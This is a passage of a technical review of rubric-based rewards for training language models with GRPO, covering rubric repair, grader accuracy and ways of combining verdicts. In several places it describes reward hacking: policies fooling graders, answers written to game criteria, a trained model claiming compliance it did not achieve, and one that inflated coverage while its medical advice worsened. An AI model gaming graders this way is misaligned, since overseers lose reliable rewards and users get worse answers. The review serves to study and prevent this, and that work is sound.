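| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% |

If a faulty rubric swaps the rewards of the two best answers, the probability of the best one falls from 72.9% to 26.8%. Swapping the rewards of the two worst answers changes their probabilities by about 0.1 percentage points.

This is more accurate late in training than early on. A policy that can't yet write excellent answers will fail every criterion that only excellent answers meet, so those criteria give GRPO no training signal. The rubric still needs criteria that separate poor answers from decent ones.

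### Writing answers to test a criterion

The methods so far mainly test criteria on answers that models happened to give, which may not show what a criterion does. *Rubrics on Trial* instead writes answers to test each criterion. It starts with an empty rubric, and in each round a model proposes a new criterion or splits an existing one. Another model writes an answer that meets the whole rubric, including the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible to break only that criterion. A language model compares the two answers without seeing the rubric. If it prefers the edited answer or finds them equal, the method rejects the criterion.

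Editing an answer to remove what a criterion requires can damage it in ways unrelated to the criterion's value. In one example, the question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. The original answer factorises 21, 27 and 33, then explains why 29 is prime. Removing these steps leaves only the letter of the correct option, so the original wins the comparison even though answering the question doesn't require two separate steps.

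The method therefore builds a second pair in the opposite direction. A model first writes the best answer it can while breaking the criterion. In this case, the answer is that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. The model then edits that answer to meet the criterion by splitting the explanation in two. The judge rates the two versions equally good, so the method rejects the criterion. A criterion stays only if meeting it improves the answer in both pairs.

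Comparing answers seems to work better than asking a model to read the rubrics. In one experiment, a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics, and other models had to identify the better version. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 40% of the time when it read the rubrics and 91% when it compared answers that satisfied them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 15% to 76%. Scores that far below 50% suggest that models reading two rubrics tend to favour the one with more criteria.

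Over nine sets of preference pairs, the full method averaged 79.2%, compared with 71.1% for rubrics written in one step. The average was 76.1% without the second pair of answers and 74.3% when the judge read rubrics instead of answers. The paper also proves that we can predict which rubric will train the better policy by comparing answers that satisfy each one. The main proof assumes that the trained policy satisfies its whole rubric and otherwise changes as little as possible. A policy that learns to fool the grader would break that assumption.

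### Writing answers to exploit a rubric

A rubric can have a gap even when every criterion in it is useful. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps by attacking the rubric before training starts. In their system, RubricArmor, one model writes an answer intended to meet every criterion but still fail the task, and states what is wrong with it. The fever answer with the dangerous dose of paracetamol would be one such answer.

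The grader first confirms that the answer gets full marks. A second model receives the task, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric, and decides whether the defect is real and serious. If it is, a third model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch it. The system accepts the change if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

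RubricArmor averaged 77.1% on the same nine sets, compared with 70.1% for its starting rubrics. Most of this gain depended on the attacking model writing answers that met the rubric but were deliberately bad. The average fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible defects, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but didn't try to make them bad. On JudgeBench, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Rubricon's largest gain also came from deliberately bad answers, which makes this the best-supported kind of repair.

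More than half of the prompts reach the early stop. That may mean the rubric has no serious gap left, or that the attacking model wasn't good enough to find one. The same model attacks the rubric, confirms the defects and repairs the criteria, so a fault it doesn't recognise will pass through every stage. A policy in training also makes many more than seven attempts.

### Labels, model calls and outside evidence

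| Method | Preference labels | Answers used to test the criteria | Reason to trust a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | One per pair | The labelled pair | The rubric leads a judge to the labelled winner |
| RRD | None | Eight from strong models, plus some from a weak one | It doesn't favour the weak model or repeat another criterion |
| Rubricon | None | Five strong, three weak, plus generated bad answers | Its edge isn't clearly negative, and a weak answer can't easily meet it |
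| Chasing the Tail | None | High-quality answers | It separates excellent answers |
| Rubrics on Trial | None | Four for each proposed criterion | A judge without the rubric prefers the answers that meet it |
| RubricArmor | None | One or more attacks per round | It catches a defect that a judge without the rubric confirmed |

Label agreement is the only method that can use human judgement of the particular answers, and only when people supplied the labels. The other methods need no labels but make more model calls. Rubricon grades eight answers three times each, which takes 24 verdicts per criterion. Its five drafts contain about 103 criteria in total, so it needs roughly 2,500 verdicts per prompt to choose a draft, a step that contributed almost nothing. Rubrics on Trial writes four answers for each proposed criterion, checks each against the whole rubric, and continues for up to ten rounds.

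A developer filters and repairs a rubric once per prompt, but a long rubric adds grading work throughout training. With 16 answers in a GRPO group, a rubric of 32 criteria needs 512 verdicts every time the prompt comes up, compared with 80 for a rubric of five.

It is harder to say which method gives the best rubrics, because the papers disagree. These are their accuracies for the same three approaches, the first on JudgeBench with GPT-4o and the other two averaged over nine sets:

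| Paper | One-step rubrics | RRD, equal weights | Chasing the Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 42.9 | 70.0 | 67.6 |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | 71.1 | 71.6 | 76.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 70.1 | 72.1 | 74.0 |

RRD beats Chasing the Tail in its own paper but loses to it in the two later papers, where RRD barely improves on one-step rubrics. The sample answers may explain the difference. RRD did much worse without Gemini's answers, and the later papers appear to have used a single model for all the generation.

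*Rubrics on Trial* and *Rubric Armor* share a lead author, and both report results on JudgeBench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the generator and GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. In the first paper, one-step rubrics scored 67.3%, and the full method raised this to 78.8%. In the second, one-step rubrics scored 83.5% before any repair. Differences in the generator's instructions or reasoning settings probably explain this 16.2-point gap between the one-step scores, which is larger than the gain from either method. A developer should therefore try improving the first prompt before adding several rounds of repair.

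## Checking the model that grades the criteria

Even a well-repaired rubric depends on the model that applies it. A grader can mark a criterion as met when the answer doesn't meet it (a false positive) or as unmet when it does (a false negative). Better criteria make both mistakes rarer but don't eliminate them.

### What grading errors do to the reward

Let *p* be the share of equally weighted criteria that an answer really meets. If the grader accepts unmet criteria at a rate *a* and rejects met ones at a rate *b*, the answer gets credit for *p*(1 − *b*) of the criteria correctly and for (1 − *p*)*a* of them by mistake. The expected score is

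$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + p(1-a-b)$$

With *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05, an answer that meets half the criteria scores 0.575 on average, and the expected gap between any two answers shrinks by a quarter. Neither changes which answer scores higher on average, and GRPO subtracts the group mean anyway.

The scatter around the average is a bigger problem. If the errors are independent, an answer that meets three of five criteria outscores one that meets two in only 62% of comparisons. They tie in 28%, and the worse answer wins in the remaining 10%. Over many prompts these mistakes roughly cancel, so random errors mainly slow training down.

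Errors that depend on an answer's style don't cancel out. Suppose the grader accepts unmet criteria 20% of the time in plain answers but 40% of the time in confident ones. A confident answer that meets only 32% of the criteria then scores about as well as a plain one that meets 50%. The policy can raise its reward on every prompt by sounding confident. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* similarly notes that grading errors add noise to a test on fixed answers, but a systematic error becomes an incentive in training.

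### Testing graders one criterion at a time

Tests of graders usually report balanced accuracy, the average of the grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. In the notation above, balanced accuracy *B* is 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2, so the share of the gap between two answers that remains after grading is 2*B* − 1. This share is 80% for a grader with 90% balanced accuracy and zero for a grader that guesses, which has 50%.

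Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, introduce RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 cases that each pair one output with one criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The other 843 concern transcripts of coding agents at work, which average 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every case independently, agreed on 90.4% of them, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. These are some of the balanced accuracies, in per cent:

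| Grader | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models grade about as accurately as people. A small model chosen to save money may be good enough for reports but not for transcripts, where Qwen3.5-9B would preserve only about 43% of the gap between two answers. The researchers removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the remaining ones were cleaner than most generated criteria.

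Grading models mostly erred by giving full credit for partial fulfilment or by adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. GPT-5.4 graded coding transcripts strictly but reports leniently, so a developer can't correct for a model's leniency once and reuse the correction on other tasks.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on 3,486 cases about following instructions, all labelled by models. Four models first judged the criteria, and the easy set contains the cases on which all four agreed after a closer look. Two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the remaining disputes, and the hard set contains the cases on which those two agreed. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set.

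The second figure is close to chance, but the hard set contains only cases on which strong graders had disagreed, so the figure doesn't measure GPT-4o's accuracy on an ordinary rubric. o3 has the top score on the hard set, 84.8%, but it also helped decide the labels. When people checked a sample of 160 cases, they agreed with the labels 85.0% of the time. Small differences between the leading graders' scores are therefore weak evidence that one grader is better than another.

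### Repeatability and accuracy

*Rubricon* compares graders with experts on more than 3,400 verdicts about professional tasks. Over eight runs, GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of the criteria. Its agreement with the experts was much lower, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.581. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better, with kappas of 0.556 to 0.580.

Some of the disagreement is probably because the verdicts are hard. On a subset of 367 criteria, people without the relevant expertise matched the experts 64.0% of the time, and GPT-5 mini did so 72.5% of the time.

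Asking the same grader several times removes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. On RuVerBench, most of the gain from majority voting came within three to five votes, and the gain was larger on coding transcripts than on reports.

A panel of different models can also remove errors that one model makes consistently, provided the others don't share them. Peng and colleagues found little overlap between the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaging 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on transcripts. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors in cases where Jev, a commercial model built to choose between options, was confident but disagreed with the label. Language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts on those cases.

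The two results are compatible because the second covers only errors made with confidence. Some of those may be mistakes in the labels. Others may be answers that look right to any model, and a panel would help least with these.

### Order, wording and self-preference

When a grader scores several criteria in one call, the order of the criteria affects their scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reordered the criteria for grading stories and news summaries and found that a criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion.

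The instructions to the grader matter too, but no wording suits every model. When Peng and colleagues told graders to require explicit and complete fulfilment of each criterion, Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding transcripts rose by 11.8 points and Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. Telling graders to accept equivalent wording lowered the scores of five of the six models tested on the transcripts. A developer who changes the grader should therefore test the prompt again.

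Graders also favour their own answers, even on criteria that a program could check. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on formatting and coding tasks with objective criteria. Some graders were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was their own. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and using several graders reduced the bias but did not remove it.

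Hiding which model wrote each answer is unlikely to reduce a grader's self-preference much. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing this information reduced self-preference slightly, by about 8%, although the researchers had expected an increase. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias.

Self-preference is a clear problem when comparing models, but its effect on GRPO is less obvious. The policy writes all the answers in a group, so a bias that favours them all equally cancels out. The bias affects training only if the grader favours some of the policy's answers more than others, such as those closest to the grader's usual style. This could happen when a model grades its own answers, as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 do.

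There is less evidence that graders favour rubrics they wrote themselves. Rubricon relies on outside signals because, according to the paper, models can't properly judge their own rubrics, but this claim is about reviewing a rubric rather than applying it to answers.

### Extracting a value and checking it with a program

A program can decide some criteria in place of a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, researchers at Huawei split the criteria for questions about images between programs and models. If a criterion requires the answer to give a certain time, for example, a model copies the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. Models judge the remaining criteria, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference. About 61% of the criteria in the grader's training data were assigned to a program.

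The program has to check a value rather than the model's judgement. If the model could report "true" for "the man in the red hat stands left of the bicycle", the program would only confirm that judgement. The system therefore gives the rubric generator a short list of permitted checks for each task.

The researchers also hide the correct time and the image from the model that extracts the time from an answer. If it could see the correct time, it might copy that instead of reading the answer. If it could see the image, it might solve the problem itself and attribute its own solution to the answer.

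To test these precautions, they wrote 1,000 bad answers of four kinds and measured how often the grader gave undeserved credit, in per cent:

| Grader | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Can see the image | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Can see the correct values | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
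| No program | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

On ordinary answers, all four versions were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate, and the version without a program was slightly better than the others, so a test on ordinary answers alone would have missed the benefit of every precaution. The remaining 18.0% is still high, since a policy that finds such an answer will be rewarded for repeating it.

### Tools and dedicated graders

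Language models are bad at counting, which matters when a criterion limits the number of words or letters. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained ReVeR, a grader with 4 billion parameters that can write and run Python programs. In one example, the user wants the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times. One answer contains 16 and the other 13. Rubric-ARM's grader, which only reads the answers, preferred the one with 13 in all six attempts. ReVeR counted with a program and chose correctly in all six.

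A program also can't be persuaded by what an answer claims about itself. A policy that Liu and Wang trained with Rubric-ARM's grader began to end some answers by claiming to have followed the instructions. Such a claim can't make a program miscount words, though it might still sway ReVeR on criteria that need judgement. On preference pairs built from IFEval, ReVeR was right 81.4% of the time and Rubric-ARM 70.8%, but on ordinary chat in RewardBench, ReVeR was right 81.0% of the time and Rubric-ARM 89.4%. The two systems also write different rubrics, so the tool doesn't fully explain either difference.

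Training can make a modest model a much better grader. The Huawei researchers had several leading models grade sample answers and used the median verdict as the label. Before training, their grader handled 71.7% of criteria correctly. Imitating the labelled examples raised this to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 95.0%. Part of the improvement came from learning the output format and which check to use, but accuracy also rose on criteria that needed judgement, from 77.0% to 93.1%. These figures measure agreement with the leading models, so a mistake most of them share would count as correct.

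A dedicated grader doesn't have to generate text. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026), built at the company CobuildX, turns the answer and each possible verdict into vectors and picks the verdict whose vector is closest to the answer's. It can store the verdicts' vectors and reuse them for every answer. Each judgement takes about 28 milliseconds, however long the descriptions of the verdicts are. A general Qwen3-8B judge took 516 milliseconds when each description was 3,000 tokens long, but only 32 milliseconds when each was 10 tokens long. Most rubrics used in training have short yes-or-no criteria, so the speed advantage would be small for them.

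RubriX was right on 75.4% of judgements with unfamiliar rubrics from the same sources as its training data, compared with 49.8% for the Qwen3-8B judge. On HealthBench it was 4.8 points less accurate than Jev. All three judges' rankings of the legal answers from JudgmentBench had almost no correlation with the lawyers' scores.

### One criterion per call

Judging each criterion in a separate call keeps the order of the list from affecting the verdict, and it usually makes the grader more accurate. In RubricEval, GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% when it judged criteria separately and 70.4% when it judged the whole list at once, giving reasons in both cases. Separate calls with reasons also made different graders' scores more similar. When three models graded the same set of answers as whole lists without reasons, the overall scores they gave ranged from 55% to 80%, compared with 62% to 74% when they used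 separate calls and gave reasons.

The benefit of grading each criterion in a separate call depends on how much text the grader has to search. On RuVerBench's research reports, putting several criteria in one call made little consistent difference. On coding transcripts, every model Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points.

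*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, recommends using a single rubric for the whole answer by default. It suggests considering item-by-item grading for smaller models or long lists of criteria, but only after checking that it does better. The study's aim is cheap evaluation of open-ended tasks, where an error in one criterion may matter less than it does in a reward.

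Separate calls take more compute because the grader rereads the answer for every criterion. For a 7,100-token report, a rubric of 32 criteria and a GRPO group of 16, the grader would read about 3.6 million tokens of reports per prompt, compared with about 114,000 with one call per report. Caching the repeated text reduces the compute needed for separate calls, and in practice the difference can be much smaller. *SAJA* (2026), a method that asks all its questions in one call, reports savings of up to 4.8 times.

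Choosing a cheaper grader can save as much. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash cost five to six times less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked three research agents in the same order. Their scores differed considerably, with OpenAI's agent getting 0.771 from Gemini and 0.620 from Claude. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts, so they could give a policy different rewards even though they ranked the three agents the same way.

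### Reasoning at length, with or without a rubric

A developer could also spend the computation on letting the grader reason before it decides. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared this with adding a rubric. Their graders chose the better of two answers in RewardBench. For Qwen3-4B, averaging the four parts of the benchmark equally gives these results:

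| Grader | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on safety (%) | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no rubric | 79.1 | 84.2 | 1.0 |
| Rubric only | 84.0 | 95.3 | 1.3 |
| Reasoning only | 89.7 | 87.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning improved accuracy about twice as much as the rubric did, which is a fair argument against relying on a rubric alone. But the rubric improved accuracy slightly more per unit of added computation, and it did much better on safety, where the right verdict depends on a policy the grader must be given. The rubrics were also written for each type of task, not for each prompt. Most importantly, Jayarao and colleagues don't report results for reasoning and a rubric together, so their experiment can't show that a rubric adds little once the grader reasons.

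Rubrics and reasoning seem to partly substitute for each other. Auto-Rubric brought only a small gain with a reasoning judge on RM-Bench, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that the amount of reasoning mattered mainly when the grader had no rubric. *Reasoning Is Not Free* found that reasoning helps judges with mathematics and code but brings little benefit on simpler tasks and can even hurt.

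Rubrics and step-by-step reasoning work better together when the rubric contains something the judge wouldn't have worked out itself. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, found that rubrics improved error detection in final reports by up to 33.7 points, with the largest gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning helped only the judges that could make good use of the rubric. Rubrics had mixed effects when judges checked the agents' intermediate steps, and sometimes made weaker judges worse.

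## Combining the verdicts into one reward

A grader returns a list of verdicts, but GRPO needs one number for each answer. The rule for combining the verdicts determines whether an answer can make up for a serious omission by doing well on minor criteria.

### Weighted sums and single scores

Researchers call the usual weighted average explicit aggregation, because the developer sets every weight and can see what each verdict contributes. The formula given earlier needs positive weights, but many rubrics also contain penalties, which have negative ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard form for these rubrics:

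$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

The denominator counts only the positive weights, and clipping raises any negative result to 0. Suppose the aspirin item in the fever rubric became "Recommends aspirin", with a weight of −0.9. An answer that mentions fluids and clothing but recommends aspirin would get (0.6 − 0.9)/2.3, clipped to 0, the same score as an answer with no advice at all. With the original wording, the two answers score 0.19 and 0.28, so GRPO can still learn that the first is worse.

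*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights may contribute unequally if the grader gives partial scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. If meeting one criterion moves the grader's score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another moves it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this but produce many ties.

In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score. Gunjal and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways on medicine and science, and implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. They describe fixed weights as hard to tune and sometimes brittle. In a separate experiment, removing labels such as Essential and Important from the rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the labels may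 not have been a good basis for weights.

A single score also saves compute because, as *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) notes, it avoids a separate call for each criterion. But it is much harder to check. With explicit aggregation, a developer can see which criterion lowered an answer's score, correct a wrong verdict, or change a weight and recompute every reward without calling the grader again. If the grader only returns a 6, nobody can tell how much urgent care counted compared with light clothing, or whether the grader will weigh them the same way in the next answer.

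*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that a single verdict on the whole list dilutes the signal about each criterion, which is on the order of 1/*K*² for *K* equally weighted criteria. The same problem applies to weighted sums, because GRPO uses only the total. The paper's method instead compares answers on one criterion at a time.

### When minor items outweigh an essential one

In the earlier table of replies about the feverish baby, answer B met only the urgent-care and aspirin criteria and scored 1.9/3.2, or 0.594. Answer C met every criterion except urgent care and scored 2.2/3.2, or 0.688.

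The gap is small, but standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight answers like B and eight like C, the mean is 0.641 and the standard deviation is 0.047. Each B gets an advantage of −1 and each C gets +1, as they would if the gap were 0.9. Without the division, as in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the advantages would be much smaller but would still wrongly favor C.

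Now suppose the developer puts the urgent care and aspirin criteria in one group, with a combined weight of 1.9, and the other three in a second group, with a weight of 1.3. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Advantage | Grouped | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.594 | −1 | 0.594 | +1 |
| C | 0.688 | +1 | 0.406 | −1 |

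The criteria, weights and verdicts are the same in both cases, but GRPO now favours the answer that could save the baby's life.

### Higher coverage and worse medical advice

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on prompts from RubricHub, using a weighted sum of medical criteria as the reward. They then graded the model's answers to HealthBench questions for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the rubrics used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

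Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and the answers became about four times as long. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. Two graders that weren't given a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they judged consistently. Mahmoud and colleagues had reported a similar reversal and attributed it to what the rubrics left out.

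The researchers instead blame the fixed price that a weighted sum puts on each criterion. If the policy meets criterion *i* with probability *p*, the expected reward, ignoring clipping, is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising any *p* by ten percentage points therefore adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. Recognising that a baby needs urgent care takes clinical judgement, which a small model often lacks, while mentioning fluids takes one sentence. If the two criteria have equal weights, mentioning fluids is the easier way to raise the reward. Easy behaviours also appear more often in the policy's samples, so GRPO has more chances to reinforce them.

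Before any training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. On a 100-point scale, naming a specific item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing the answer. Recommending a needless, risky test made almost no difference, because no criterion ruled it out.

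### Grouping criteria that must hold together

Their remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups based on the stages of a task. For a medical emergency, these are ruling out dangerous causes, investigating further, and deciding where the patient should go. Let *q* be 1 if the answer complies with a criterion, which for a penalty means avoiding the fault. The reward is

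$$s_k = \prod_{i \in k} q_i, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in k} |w_i|, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_k W_k s_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

If the policy meets the criteria independently, the benefit of improving criterion *i* becomes

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

When the reward multiplies the verdicts on eight criteria, the value of improving one depends on how often the policy meets the other seven. If it meets each of them independently 95% of the time, the improvement is worth 5.6 times as much as under an equally weighted sum. If it meets each only half the time, the improvement is worth 0.06 times as much, so an easy criterion earns very little while the policy often fails the others.

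Grouping can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, so ProRubric adds a failure clause to each group. The clause describes a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. A model rewrites the group as a short paragraph ending with this clause, and the grader judges the answer against the whole paragraph and returns one verdict.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B. The trained models' scores are averages over three runs, and the grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, played no part in computing the training rewards:

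| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

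Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because answers that were 42% shorter were hardly any more appropriate. Changing the weights, including tripling those of critical criteria, didn't help either. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them did help, which is the best evidence that aggregation matters.

The choice of grader changes the size of the loss but not its direction. GPT-5.6-luna ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1 when the grader came from the same family as the one used in training. That grader was more lenient towards the trained model's long answers, so a developer who relied on it would have underestimated the loss.

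The KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting point, protected appropriateness mainly by preventing the model from learning. At a strength of 0.04, the weighted sum scored 49.3 for appropriateness but only 28.4 for coverage. A weaker penalty of 0.01 worked better with ProRubric, which scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, and its answers were half as long as without the penalty. The weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7 at that strength. For a medical model, ProRubric with this mild penalty looks like a better compromise than the headline version.

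Without the penalty, ProRubric still scores 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The reward adds the groups' weights together, so an answer that fails one group can still earn credit in another by including extra material. Answers average 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

The evidence for strict grouping is weaker than the evidence against adding up separate verdicts. Giving partial credit within each ProRubric group worked about as well (36.3). One overall score matched ProRubric without any rewriting and did slightly better with Qwen3-8B (47.6 against 45.8). This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding in favour of implicit aggregation.

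The choice of criteria also matters, not just how they are aggregated. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With a weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. They leave it out of ProRubric because it closely resembles what the test measures, but a developer who knows that answers should be focused has good reason to include it. ProRubric reached 43.1 with the criterion added.

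A model trained to imitate RubricHub's sample answers scored higher still on appropriateness, at 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. RubricHub had chosen each sample as the best of six by rubric score, so rubrics can help select training examples even when training a model directly to maximise rubric scores does harm. However, imitation lowered accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, from 65.2% to 59.5%.

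The pattern also varies by subject. On a set of general appropriateness criteria, training with a weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The science criteria often require whole derivations, which a model can't satisfy just by mentioning a term.

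### Setting the reward to zero

A stricter rule, often called a gate, gives an answer no reward if it fails an essential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies the gate when an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, applies it when an agent fails any mandatory requirement. With a gate on urgent care, answer C would get 0 and answer B would keep its 0.594.

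*FACES* (2026), a study of emotional support conversations, compares four rules for combining scores on 1,829 existing responses. With a weighted sum, 2.4% of the top-ranked quarter had a critical failure. With a gate, a geometric mean, or a rule based on the weakest dimension, none did. The 2.4% is only 11 responses, and the comparison involved no training.

A gate can cause trouble during training. If the policy recommends urgent care only 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 answers will contain no answer that recommends it. Every answer in those groups gets 0, so the policy learns nothing from them, even about aspirin.

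In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme gate that rewards an answer only if it meets every required criterion. On their test of questions about images, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 42.6 before training and 42.8 after training with this gate, while training with a weighted sum raised its score to 47.1. A developer can avoid this problem by starting with a weighted sum and adding the gate once the policy meets the essential criteria reasonably often.

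### Adapting weights to the policy

A criterion can be important without being useful for training at a given moment. Tyagi and colleagues found that 45% to 51% of the weight within each category of criteria went to items that either all of a new policy's answers met or none did. Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights as a starting point and multiplies each by a factor that depends on how much the answers differ. For a criterion with pass rate *p*,

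$$g = \sqrt{p(1-p) + 0.0001}, \qquad \alpha = \text{clip}_{[0.67,\,1.5]}\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{g}{\bar{g}}\right)$$

where the bar marks the weighted average for the category. The factor moves a fifth of the way towards this target after each pass through the data. Each category, such as truthfulness or style, keeps the same total share of the reward.

In a one-category rubric, weight on saturated criteria shrinks all the gaps between the answers' rewards by the same factor. Standard GRPO, which POW3R uses, cancels this effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. POW3R can still help by shifting weight among the criteria on which the answers differ, and by restoring the influence of a category that has many saturated criteria.

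POW3R beat the plain weighted sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points across three models on each of two datasets. Nearly half of the gain came from giving each category an equal share, which needs no adaptation. Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps, but this estimate is rough because the published figures come from one model with checkpoints 83 steps apart.

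These adaptive weights don't solve the problem with the fever rubric. Suppose a group contains 4 answers like B and 12 like C, and the pass rates stay the same. POW3R would raise the weights by 19% for the four criteria on which the answers differ, and lower the aspirin weight by a third. The gap in favour of C would grow from 0.094 to 0.107.

Other methods give more weight to the criteria the policy fails most often. In *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains general-purpose agents, each criterion's weight is its failure rate plus a constant, divided by the total. This raised the evaluation score from about 0.70 to 0.75 near step 110. *Focal Reward* (2026) follows a similar principle. *MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts weights for whole classes of criteria and limits the changes so that they don't override the rubric's priorities. All these methods risk giving more weight to criteria that the policy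 fails because the criteria themselves are wrong, such as the item about "immulcifiers", which a policy should ignore.

A developer can instead fit the weights to data when a task has a checkable outcome, though most rubric tasks don't. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) does this for coding agents by choosing weights that rank past attempts in the same order as their final results.

### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

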